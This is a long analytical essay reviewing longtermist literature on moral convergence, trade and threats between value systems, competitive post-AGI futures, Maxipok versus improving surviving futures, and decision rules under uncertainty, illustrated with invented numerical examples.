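People might not want to follow advice that challenges their values. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a policy rather than whether their values are mistaken. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that they would spend the money on strangers if they reflected endlessly, and still buy the present. A sound argument may also fail to persuade a listener who lacks the background to follow it, just as a Sumerian priest would struggle to understand an explanation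 of online privacy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would reject the advice of their wiser selves. That is a guess, and people who grew up with very good advisers might trust them more.

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If they are right, careful thinkers could converge on those facts, but the facts may be strange and demanding. People could accept them and still not act on them, just as many people accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely believe a moral claim without feeling some motivation to act on it. If so, people who don't want to feel that motivation have a reason to avoid learning the moral facts.

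Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. On one version, subjectivism, the best outcome for someone to promote is the one they would prefer after ideal reflection. This makes it easier for people to act on their moral views but harder to see why different people's views would match. Even two people who become classical utilitarians have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They also have to choose how much to trust their intuitions when they reflect, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. When few futures count as mostly great, a small difference on any of these points could lose most of the value.

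Some readers replied that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want too. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever. Their argument is persuasive as long as only a narrow range of futures counts as good. Someone with an easygoing view doesn't need everyone else to agree with them, because many futures would satisfy them.

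The argument also counts against a popular middle position, that humans would converge with one another but AIs would not converge with them. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead people to one narrow target. If people converge because of something more powerful, such as the quality of the arguments or the felt goodness of an experience, AIs and aliens might converge with them for the same reason.

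### Would wealth make people generous?

Most people care a great deal about their own comfort and a little about the world at large. A third house adds less to the owner's life than the first did, while saving the thousandth child does as much good as saving the first. A footnote in *Convergence and Compromise* represents this with a simple utility function:

U(x, y) = f(x) + y,

where x is what a person spends on themselves, y is what they spend on altruistic ends, and f rises more and more slowly. They do best by spending on themselves until another unit of money adds only one unit to f, and giving away everything beyond that. Suppose f(x) = 50 ln x, with money in thousands of dollars. Then the switch comes at $50,000. Someone with $100,000 gives away half, and someone with $1 billion gives away 99.995%. If they cared about others a thousand times less, they would start giving only at $50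 million, but they would still give away 95% of the billion. AI could make the people who decide how society uses its resources millions of times richer than anyone is today, so even faint altruism might determine what happens to most of the galaxies.

Today's billionaires don't behave like this. Together they own about $16 trillion. At an assumed return of 5% after inflation, that earns them $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or roughly 6%. The giving figure is estimated from the roughly $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022, since billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth.

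Comparing billionaires' giving with their income makes them look less generous than comparing it with their spending would, because they reinvest most of what they earn. Giving may be 20% to 50% of their spending, which would put their spending at $100 billion to $250 billion a year and their saving at $550 billion to $700 billion. What eventually happens to those savings therefore matters far more than this year's donations. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 6% figure as weak evidence, which is about right.

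A deeper problem is that y in the formula need not be moral. It can be any want that more resources keep satisfying at the same rate. Someone might want a million blissful copies of themselves, ever more shrines to their own image, or a collection of galaxies. Two rivals might each want more galaxy-sized artworks than the other, and neither would ever have enough. Great wealth would therefore shift spending towards whatever people never tire of, which could be vanity or a mistaken ideology as easily as the good of others.

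Altruists might still gain a larger share of wealth over time if they are more patient. Someone who cares about future people as much as present ones has a reason to save while others consume, though people can also save for selfish reasons. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%, they will own half after about 240 years. That is too late if a few people permanently settle the main questions within decades of AGI.

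Markets could make life much better than it is now even if nobody aims at the good, but they could still miss most of what is possible. Adam Smith's butcher and baker fed the town by looking after their own interests, and humanity has become far richer although few people were trying to enrich it. But self-interest gives nobody a reason to create happy people who won't benefit them, and it may give some a reason to create useful servants who are miserable.

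### What trade could achieve

People who never agree might each get most of what they want by trading. Suppose two groups divide 20 nearby star systems and 200 distant ones equally, so each has 10 nearby and 100 distant. One group, the homebodies, values a nearby system at 10 units and a distant one at 1. The other, the expanders, values every system at 1. The homebodies therefore value their share at 200, and the expanders value theirs at 110. If the expanders trade their 10 nearby systems for 50 distant ones, the value of the homebodies' share to them rises to 250 and the value of the expanders' share to them rises to 150, without either group changing its values.

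People can trade over moral aims in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority that wants a common-sense utopia and a smaller group of total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly the best future they could hope for. Superintelligence could help find such bargains and make unbreakable contracts. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the most likely route to a mostly-great future, provided people with the right values hold some share of power. A share of one in a million, or about 8,000 people today, might be enough.

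Trade helps much less when both sides want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, because if each side values all galaxies equally, neither gains by swapping them. Both sides could still benefit if they used the same resources for something they both value. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create minds that have both. If each side has half the resources, it can reach half of its maximum alone, so the shared project is better for both only if it achieves more than half of the maximum by each side's standard. Groups with similar values can find it especially hard to make deals that benefit both, since two people devoted to different gods, for instance, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

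This matters because the correct moral view may be one on which more resources are always better, and great wealth could lead many other people to hold views of that kind. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people whose wants keep growing with their wealth as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of that group, and not all of them would have found the right moral view.

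### Threats and concentrated power

People who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob hates cruelty, and Alice threatens to torture animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob is worse off whether he gives in or refuses. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, which puts them at a disadvantage.

Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage. Suppose carrying them out takes 1% of all resources, and the other 99% go to goods as intense as the threatened harms. If goods and harms count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of the maximum. If harms count ten times as much, it is worth 0.89, and if they count a hundred times as much, it is worth −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

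Moorhouse and MacAskill examine what trade could achieve depending on which moral view is correct. The table applies to a world in which power is widely spread and no early decision has already ruled out the best futures.

| If the correct moral view | Mostly-great future if some threats are carried out? | If nobody carries out threats? |
|---|---|---|
| limits how good a future can be, subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, and gives them similar weight | Likely | Likely |
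| does the same but gives bads much more weight | Unlikely | Likely |
| limits how good a future can be, and counts goods and bads separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than extinction | Likely |
| sets no limit, and gives goods and bads similar weight | Uncertain, and unlikely unless others can share the same resources | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| sets no limit, and gives bads much more weight | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless others can share the same resources |

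Preventing threats would help on most of these views, but nobody has shown how to do it. Laws already forbid blackmail and threats of violence, but they don't cover every threat to create something another person finds terrible. Deciding fairly which of these threats to forbid could be difficult. There is little public research on the problem, partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge of threats will encourage people to make them.

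Concentrated power undermines trade more simply, because trade can only help if someone with the right values takes part. Suppose one person in 1,000 has them. If ten people chosen at random hold all the power, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them has the right values. If 10,000 people chosen at random share power, the chance is over 99.99%. Real rulers are not chosen at random, and people who seize power may be less likely than average to care about strangers.

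Democracy isn't a complete answer either, because a majority can ban something that it has little use for but a minority values highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of most rich countries prohibiting MDMA and psychedelic drugs. A future majority could just as casually ban the kind of society that a minority rightly considers best.

### Competition that nobody chose

Agreement, wealth and trade can improve the future only if people's choices determine what happens. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away,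 died or took up farming themselves. No one could decide whether humanity as a whole should make the change.

Bostrom explored where such competition might lead in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), and Hanson has studied it since the 1990s. Firms, states and AIs that sacrifice something valuable for an advantage may displace those that don't. Digital minds could evolve quickly because they are easy to copy and modify. Employers might favour copies that work harder, want less rest or fear failure more. In an extreme case that Bostrom describes, minds cease to be conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete. Hanson applied similar reasoning to space, where settlers who use all their resources to reach new stars could outnumber those who use some to enjoy the places they have already settled.

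Competition does not seem so strict in modern life. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and using more of it might make them richer. Assadi replies that this freedom may be temporary. People in rich countries live far above subsistence, but that surplus could disappear if growth reaches a physical limit and the population keeps rising. Technology also now changes so fast that competition rarely eliminates less effective practices before conditions change again. If invention slowed, there would be time for competition to eliminate them. Both arguments depend on conditions that could be centuries away.

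Assadi considers three things that could let people choose. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted, several powers could agree to ban them together, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each society could ignore its rivals. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that coordination then fails, and a 50% chance that defence then has no great advantage. The chance that all three are missing is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. If an evolutionary future would then be inevitable, its probability is at least 21%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why dismissing the danger requires high confidence in at least one safeguard.

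An evolutionary future need not be bad. Assadi defines it by the absence of choice and leaves open how much value it would have.

Coordination is the usual answer to a harmful race. Bostrom's broadest term for a world that can coordinate is "singleton", which he describes in *What is a Singleton?* as any arrangement able to solve global coordination problems. A world government is one example, but a singleton need not be a large bureaucracy.

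The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, argues that coordination solves only part of the problem. In an arms race, both sides would rather have fewer weapons, so both have a reason to sign a treaty they can trust. Better technology might make such treaties easier to enforce. But some competitors may want what the race produces. Carlsmith calls them "locusts", agents that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible.

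People with good values can often copy a rival's methods. A utilitarian and a machine that wants only paperclips could gather resources in the same way, then use them differently at the end. Locusts are harder to match because they might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which makes no sense to anyone who wants to use the galaxy. They would gain nothing from a treaty, because they have no wish to slow down. Less exotic rivals could also gain an edge by lying when others won't, by exploiting workers who suffer, or by not caring whether their successors share their values.

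Carlsmith says the size of this disadvantage in space depends on physics he isn't an expert in. If everyone can easily travel at nearly the maximum speed, and settled galaxies are easy to defend, locusts gain little by wasting resources. Otherwise, other people would have to stop locust-like values from arising or forcibly restrain those who hold them. An authority strong enough to do that everywhere would concentrate power, which makes trade between different moral views less likely to work. So unless many groups share control of it, the arrangement that protects best against competition could be one of the worst for moral diversity.

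### The search for a stable good society

Researchers held a first workshop in July 2025 to look for a way out of this problem. Its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included the question of which good arrangements, "if any", would be stable after AGI. An equilibrium here is an arrangement that persists because no one involved has both the power and a reason to overturn it.

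Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) describes a disagreement about competition between states. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented an argument, developed with Allan Dafoe, that competition sometimes forces governments to treat their citizens badly. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied with a model in which two states can reach an equilibrium that maintains their citizens' welfare. This gives some hope for a world with two dominant powers, but it doesn't show that they would reach that equilibrium, and the outcome could be different with many competing states or companies.

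David Duvenaud, one of the organisers of the post-AGI workshop, left it thinking that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which AGI arrives and human interests still count. He thought the best plan was still to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights last. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he had hoped the meeting would make more people notice the lack of a plan, but worried it would suggest that experts had the problem under control. A good arrangement may still exist, since few people have looked for one.

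Competition itself might preserve some of what people value. Humans and many other animals evolved affection, curiosity and cooperation under competitive pressure, and future minds might keep similar traits because they remain useful. The draft programme for the second workshop, in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, included a talk by the AI researcher Beren Millidge on when competition leads to recognisable values. But this would preserve only as much affection or curiosity as helps in competition, and it would not protect leisure, beauty or care for those who can offer nothing in return. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which announces the third workshop, planned for Berkeley in May 2026, asks whether any equilibrium could preserve human values that give no competitive advantage.

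## Reducing existential risk or improving the futures in which we survive

Humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still end up with only a small part of the value it might have had. Someone who wants to improve the long-run future can therefore try to prevent existential catastrophe or to make the future better if none happens. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, puts prevention first: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

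*Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's view that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously in between. Extinction fits the first case well because it either happens or doesn't. Bostrom also mentions the idea that many civilisations, once they are good enough, would gradually approach the best possible course. If so, a civilisation that had reached 1% of its possible value might be bound to reach 90%, and there would be little to gain from choosing among the futures in which we survive.

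### Dividing an action's value into two parts

MacAskill and Assadi check this reasoning by separating two ways in which an action can do good. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the expected value of the future is P × K. Now compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the person simply wastes the time or money. The action changes expected value by

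PₓKₓ − P_bK_b.

Adding and subtracting PₓK_b gives

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, the good it does by making catastrophe less likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the good it does by improving the future if no catastrophe occurs. Maxipok is a safe guide only if the actions with the highest total impact also have close to the highest existential impact.

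Existential impact and trajectory impact can have opposite signs. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a time when small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, with a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later date. If the future without this government is worth 100, the existential impact is (1.00 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −5. Under Maxipok, the government should be formed, even though the total impact is −4, a loss of about 4% of the future's value.

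Modest changes to the numbers would change the answer. At a 5% risk of extinction the two options are equally good, and at 10% the government is clearly worth having. The answer also depends on the loss lasting. If the government fell after the first thousand years of a million-year future of steady value, the total loss would be about 0.005%, far less than the 1% gain in safety. Because the example is invented, it can show that safety and quality may conflict, but not how often they will.

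### Whether futures fall into two clusters

MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption behind Maxipok "Dichotomy". It holds that the value humanity adds to the universe will almost certainly be close to either zero or some very high figure, and that nothing we do can produce an outcome in between. If so, and if futures within each cluster differ little in value, the only important effect an action can have is to shift probability from the low cluster to the high one.

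People have defended Dichotomy by arguing that surviving societies converge on what is best, that value has a low ceiling, or that the best uses of resources are vastly better than all others. The evidence for convergence is weak, a low ceiling can make survival look bad, and nobody knows how much better the best uses are. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds two general reasons to doubt Dichotomy.

Different groups may divide the universe's resources among themselves. Suppose one group uses its resources in the best possible way and every other group achieves a thousandth as much with the same amount. If the first group holds 30% of the galaxies, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum, and if it holds 31%, about 31%. People can also divide their own resources between good causes, mistaken causes and themselves. A small change in these shares makes a small, lasting difference to the value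 of the future, though it wouldn't count as preventing a catastrophe.

The number of groups matters more than this example suggests. Imagine 10,000 independent territories, each with a 10% chance of using its resources in the best way. The total would nearly always be between 9% and 11% of the maximum, so surviving futures would cluster tightly. Maxipok would still fail if someone could raise the chance in every territory at once, for instance by influencing the values people hold before they leave Earth, because that would shift the whole cluster.

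The other reason is uncertainty. Suppose someone gives equal credence to Dichotomy and to a view on which the value of the future is equally likely to be anything from zero to the maximum. Half of their probability is then spread evenly across the range, so improving a mediocre future remains worthwhile.

MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick. If the best futures are far better on the views that support Dichotomy, those views could dominate the average even if they are unlikely. But suppose someone gives 90% credence to the best uses of resources being 10 times as good as ordinary ones, 9% to their being 1,000 times as good, 0.9% to 100,000 times, and so on. If an ordinary use is worth one unit on every view, these possibilities contribute 9, 90 and 900 units to the expected value of the best use. Each further possibility contributes ten times as much as the one before, so the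 sum grows without limit. This gives us good reason to distrust this way of comparing moral views, though not to be confident that the best uses are only slightly better.

A defender of Maxipok could retreat to the weaker claim that *most* lasting changes for the worse are drastic. If most bad lock-ins leave humanity with less than a tenth of what it could have achieved, they are existential catastrophes, and Maxipok already covers them. MacAskill's own work with Moorhouse supports this defence, since it argues that a single moral mistake could deprive a civilisation of most of its possible value. The weaker claim allows exceptions, such as the world government that reduces value by only 5%, but it could still make Maxipok a good guide most of the time.

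### Comparing what is at stake

Even if Dichotomy is false, preventing catastrophe might be a better use of effort than improving the futures in which we survive. To see how much each aim could achieve, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and the future, if it does, has an expected value of 10% of the best feasible one. The overall expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, with survival still at 80%, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

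The result depends mainly on the assumption that surviving futures are worth, on average, 10% of the best feasible one. If they were worth 50%, the ratio would be 4, and if they were worth 90%, it would be less than 0.5. With MacAskill's recent estimate of 5% to 10%, the ratio is 36 or more, but few people have tried to estimate this value, and nobody can check the estimates.

Nobody can achieve complete success at either aim, so priorities depend on how much each extra dollar or year of work would achieve. In the example, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.001 to expected value, and one more percentage point of quality adds 0.008. Work on survival is therefore the better investment if the same money buys more than eight times as many points. It might, because researchers can at least name the pathogens and weapons they want to control. The easiest opportunities to improve quality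 may still be open because so few people have worked on it, though they may have neglected it because it is hard. Nobody has measured either rate of return, so we can't decide what to work on from the factor of 36 alone.

The two aims also reinforce each other. If the value of surviving futures doubled from 10% to 20%, each percentage point added to the chance of survival would be worth twice as much.

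The ratio depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose that the 10% average comes from surviving futures that are either best feasible (one in ten) or permanently worthless (nine in ten). If P is the chance of avoiding extinction, then P is 80%, K is 10% and the ratio is 36. But Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes permanently worthless futures. If P is the chance of avoiding those too, then P is only 8%, K is 100%, and trajectory work has nothing left to improve. The work of preventing worthless futures would be the same, but it would now count as reducing existential risk. The factor of 36 therefore compares preventing extinction with all work to improve the futures in which we survive, some of which Maxipok already recommends.

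### Kinds of change to a trajectory

Ord offers a finer classification of what people might do for the long-run future. On his curve of value over time, an action is worth the area between the old curve and the new one. The curve's height is v₀ today, v_τ at the end of humanity's future and v̄ on average, and τ is the length of that future in years. Ord describes four idealised changes:

- An *advancement* shifts the curve to the left, so that everything happens δt years earlier.
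- A *speed-up* compresses the curve along the time axis by a factor γ. With a 1% speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101.
- A *gain* raises the curve by a fixed amount δv at every date.
- An *enhancement* multiplies its height by a factor γ at every date.

The value of an advancement depends on whether it also brings humanity's end forward. Suppose the end date is fixed, perhaps because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable. Shifting progress a year earlier then removes one year at roughly today's level of value (v₀) and adds one at the final level (v_τ), a change of about (v_τ − v₀) × 1. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity loses a year at today's level without adding one at the final level. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of a weapon more destructive and easier to obtain than nuclear arms, which inevitably causes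 extinction soon after someone discovers it. Faster progress would bring forward that discovery, and therefore extinction.

The table applies Ord's formulas to a made-up future that lasts a million years. The curve stands at 1 unit a year today, averages 10 and ends at 12, so the total is 10 million units. The last row is for an action, with γ = 81/80, that makes humanity more likely to survive the near future. The figures omit the present chance of survival because it would scale every row equally.

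| Change | Value of the change | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year, fixed end date | (v_τ − v₀) × δt | 11 |
| Advancement of one year, end moves too | −v₀ × δt | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1%, fixed end date | (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | about 20,000 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end moves too | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | about −99,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 units a year | δv × τ | 100,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | 100,000 |
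| Rise in survival chance from 80% to 81% | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | 125,000 |

An advancement is worth so little here because its value doesn't grow with the length of the future. By the same calculation, delaying all progress by a year would lose 11 units, and raising the chance of survival by about one part in a million would offset that loss. Ord concludes that advancing progress can rival risk reduction only through its side effects, such as better defences, greater collective wisdom or better values when they become locked in.

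An enhancement and a rise in the chance of survival have the same formula, because each multiplies the value of the whole future. The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example multiplies the chance of survival by 100/99 and the value of the future by 0.95. The product is about 0.96, a loss of about 4%.

Ord nonetheless thinks it is easier to have a lasting effect by reducing existential risk. An improvement counts as an enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise, and most good ideas would have occurred to someone else later. Agriculture, for example, arose independently in at least five places, so its first inventors probably only made it happen sooner. An existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition, so preventing one passes this test more easily. An improvement usually passes only if something stops later generations from making it themselves, as a lock-in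 could. The value of enhancements therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes lock-in likely.

### When the danger continues

Preventing a catastrophe this century has a lasting effect only if another one doesn't soon follow. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a model in which each century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

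v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as the present century, but with a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999 times as much.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, counting both this century and the expected value of later ones. The expected gain is therefore f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter expected future. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth v, the value of one century, which is large but not astronomical.

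Thorstad tries several ways to restore a larger figure. If the action cuts the risk by 10% in *every* century, and that risk is 20%, the action is still worth only five-ninths of a century. If the value of a century keeps growing in proportion to the time that has passed, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth half a present century when the risk is 20%, and 50 present centuries when it is 0.2%. A higher estimate of the risk therefore lowers the value of working to reduce it, even though many people give high risk as their reason for doing that work.

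Pessimists usually answer that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period of high risk that will end if we survive it. This answer works if the period is short and the world afterwards is very safe. If risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 16 centuries. (The paper's prose gives 160, but this is a slip, since its formula and table both give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries. Similarly, someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a single weekend, but might do better to enjoy the time they have if it lasts a year.

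Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, greater wealth or space settlement would end the danger soon enough. Settlements on Mars, for example, would help against an asteroid but probably not against a hostile superintelligence. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage existential risks. For anyone who expects AGI soon, this is the most important case. Such an authority would restore much of the value of surviving this century, but it also reduces the quality of the future in the world-government example.

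Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom calculated that if Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million of them. This cut is more demanding than it sounds because it refers to total risk over a billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk in each century below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher.

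In a second example, Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. On their highest estimate of the danger, a 2% risk per century, this would save a year of life for about 12.5 cents. When Thorstad includes the other dangers humanity faces, for a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending lowers the biological risk only during this century, the cost is $250. The best global health charities can save a year of life for roughly $100.

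The number of future people may also be far smaller than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Birth rates are falling across the world, and Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. AI could make that projection irrelevant if people create large numbers of digital minds, a question Thorstad leaves open.

None of this favours improving the future over protecting it, because a short or thinly populated future is also worth less to improve. In Thorstad's first model, with a risk of 20%, a permanent 1% improvement is worth 0.04 of a century. Raising this century's chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth 0.05, or 1.25 times as much, as in Ord's example. High continuing risk reduces both values without changing how they compare, so it is a reason to doubt that either aim deserves overwhelming priority over helping people now.

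### Whose ideal defines a catastrophe

These calculations all need a line between catastrophe and an acceptable future. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that researchers have drawn it according to one ideal, which combines total utilitarianism, longtermism and the hope that humans will become something greater. Bostrom's detailed classification treats a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would then belong in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept this. They note that less than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified as consequentialists, and that only some of those are total utilitarians. They acknowledge that a rare view isn't necessarily wrong, but think it risky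 to let one guide decisions for everyone.

Ord leaves humanity's "potential" undefined and proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then hold a long reflection to work out what that potential is before making irreversible choices. But people can't tell what threatens their potential without some idea of what it is. Cremer and Kemp point out that slower technological progress looks like a danger to someone who hopes to transcend human biology and like a precaution to someone who fears new weapons. They accept that extinction is different, because almost everyone wants to avoid it for one reason or another.

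They recommend studying the probability of extinction and other disasters separately from the ethical question of how bad each would be. This would make estimates of risk easier to check, but a government couldn't use those estimates alone to choose between a small risk of extinction and a larger risk of permanent tyranny. For that choice, they suggest starting with a list of dystopias that most ethical theories reject, which is easier to agree on than an ideal. Maxipok could accommodate this change by defining an "OK outcome" as one that isn't on the list. The objection is harder to answer for anyone who wants to improve the futures in which we survive, because they have to say which acceptable futures are better than others.

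### What could replace the rule

Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so one wrong answer doesn't refute it. The fair test is how often people would do well by following it, compared with another rule they could realistically follow. MacAskill and Assadi propose the broader principle "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". They want people to work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, adds that existential risk reduction is worth as much as ever in absolute terms.

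The new principle has not yet replaced Maxipok as a practical rule. The world government easily passes the 0.1% test, but the test doesn't show whether to support it. Applying the new principle requires judging which lock-ins are negative, how bad they are and how long they would last, whereas applying Maxipok requires judging only which option makes catastrophe less likely. A sensible compromise would be to use Maxipok by default and set it aside when a safety measure does large, foreseeable and lasting harm, as the world government does.

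Preventing extinction also has wider support. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that could kill everyone, even if they disagree completely about which values or institutions should last. If one government tried to improve the values or institutions that get locked in, the others could see it as an attempt to lock in its own.

Some work on preventing extinction also offers clearer feedback. Astronomers can count the large asteroids they have found, and health agencies can test how quickly they detect a new pathogen. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a constitution has improved the next million years. This advantage is much smaller for AI. One commenter on Forethought's summary objects that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Two people who accept Maxipok could support opposite AI policies, because slowing development might reduce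 the risk, but so might pressing ahead to solve alignment before less careful developers build a dangerous system.

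## How to choose when probabilities and values are unknown

More evidence may settle some disputes about which AI policies are safer, but companies and governments are choosing now. Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities. Different rules can lead to different choices, and adding a future that everyone had overlooked can change the result.

### Three rules applied to one choice

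Suppose the government that leads in AI has three options. It can race to superintelligence. It can impose a permanent global regime that strictly limits AI. Or it can keep its options open by developing AI slowly, sharing power and avoiding irreversible commitments. The result depends on whether AI is easy to align, hard to align, or prone to tyranny, meaning that it tends to give a few people control over everyone else. The scores below are invented, with extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 100. The average treats the three cases as equally likely.

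| Option | Easy to align | Hard to align | Prone to tyranny | Average | Lowest score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 90 | 0 | 40 | 43.3 | 0 | 40 |
| Permanent regime | 40 | 40 | 5 | 28.3 | 5 | 50 |
| Keep options open | 70 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 30 | 20 |

The expected-value rule picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. If the three futures are equally likely, keeping options open scores slightly higher than racing. But the result depends on p, the probability that AI is easy to align. If the other two futures split the remaining probability equally, racing is worth 20 + 70p and keeping options open is worth 32.5 + 37.5p, so racing is better once p exceeds about 0.385. An adviser who puts p at 0.35 would recommend keeping options open, while one who puts it at 0.42 would recommend racing, and nobody has good enough evidence to choose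 between those estimates.

The worst-case rule, also called maximin, needs no probabilities. It picks the option whose lowest score is highest, which is again keeping options open. Its weakness is that it ignores each option's other scores, so it would prefer a plan that scores 31 in every future to one that scores 30 in one future and 100 in all the others.

The regret rule compares each option with the best one available in the same future. If AI is hard to align, the permanent regime scores 40 and racing scores 0, so a government that raced would have a regret of 40. The rule picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. This is again keeping options open, which is never more than 20 points behind the best choice.

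Uncertainty about values can matter as much as uncertainty about probabilities. Someone who expects a misaligned AI to cause vast suffering might score racing at −200 in the hard-to-align future. Racing would then have a higher expected value than keeping options open only if p were above about 0.85. Two people could therefore agree on a value of p between 0.385 and 0.85 and still disagree about what to do.

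### A future that nobody listed

The first table leaves out a future in which advanced AI discovers a cheap way to build a weapon that could end civilisation, and any small group can make one. Keeping options open scores 0 in this future, because a slow-moving world with dispersed power can't stop all of these groups. The permanent regime can stop them, so it scores 60. Racing scores 30, because faster progress also produces some defences in time.

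| Option | Score in the added future | Average of all four | Lowest score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Permanent regime | 60 | 36.3 | 5 | 50 |
| Keep options open | 0 | 33.8 | 0 | 60 |

Keeping options open did best under all three rules before, but now the permanent regime does best on the worst case, and racing does best on regret and on the average.

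Under the expected-value rule, the added future changes the choice only if it is likely enough. If the original three futures stay equally likely, racing scores higher than keeping options open once the new future has a probability of about 5%. Under the worst-case and regret rules, the choice changes even if that probability is one in a billion, because neither rule uses probabilities. Anyone using those rules therefore has to decide which futures are too far-fetched to list, which is itself a judgement about probability.

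Regret also depends on which options are on the list. If the government drops the permanent regime, which the regret rule would not have chosen anyway, the result changes to a tie between racing and keeping options open, each with a greatest regret of 30.

A robust option does acceptably across the futures someone has listed, so it protects against being wrong about which of them will happen, but it protects against an unlisted future only by luck.

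### Robust decision making

The practical answer is to list far more than three or four futures and keep revising the plan. RAND researchers call their version of this approach robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of planning for a best-estimate future.

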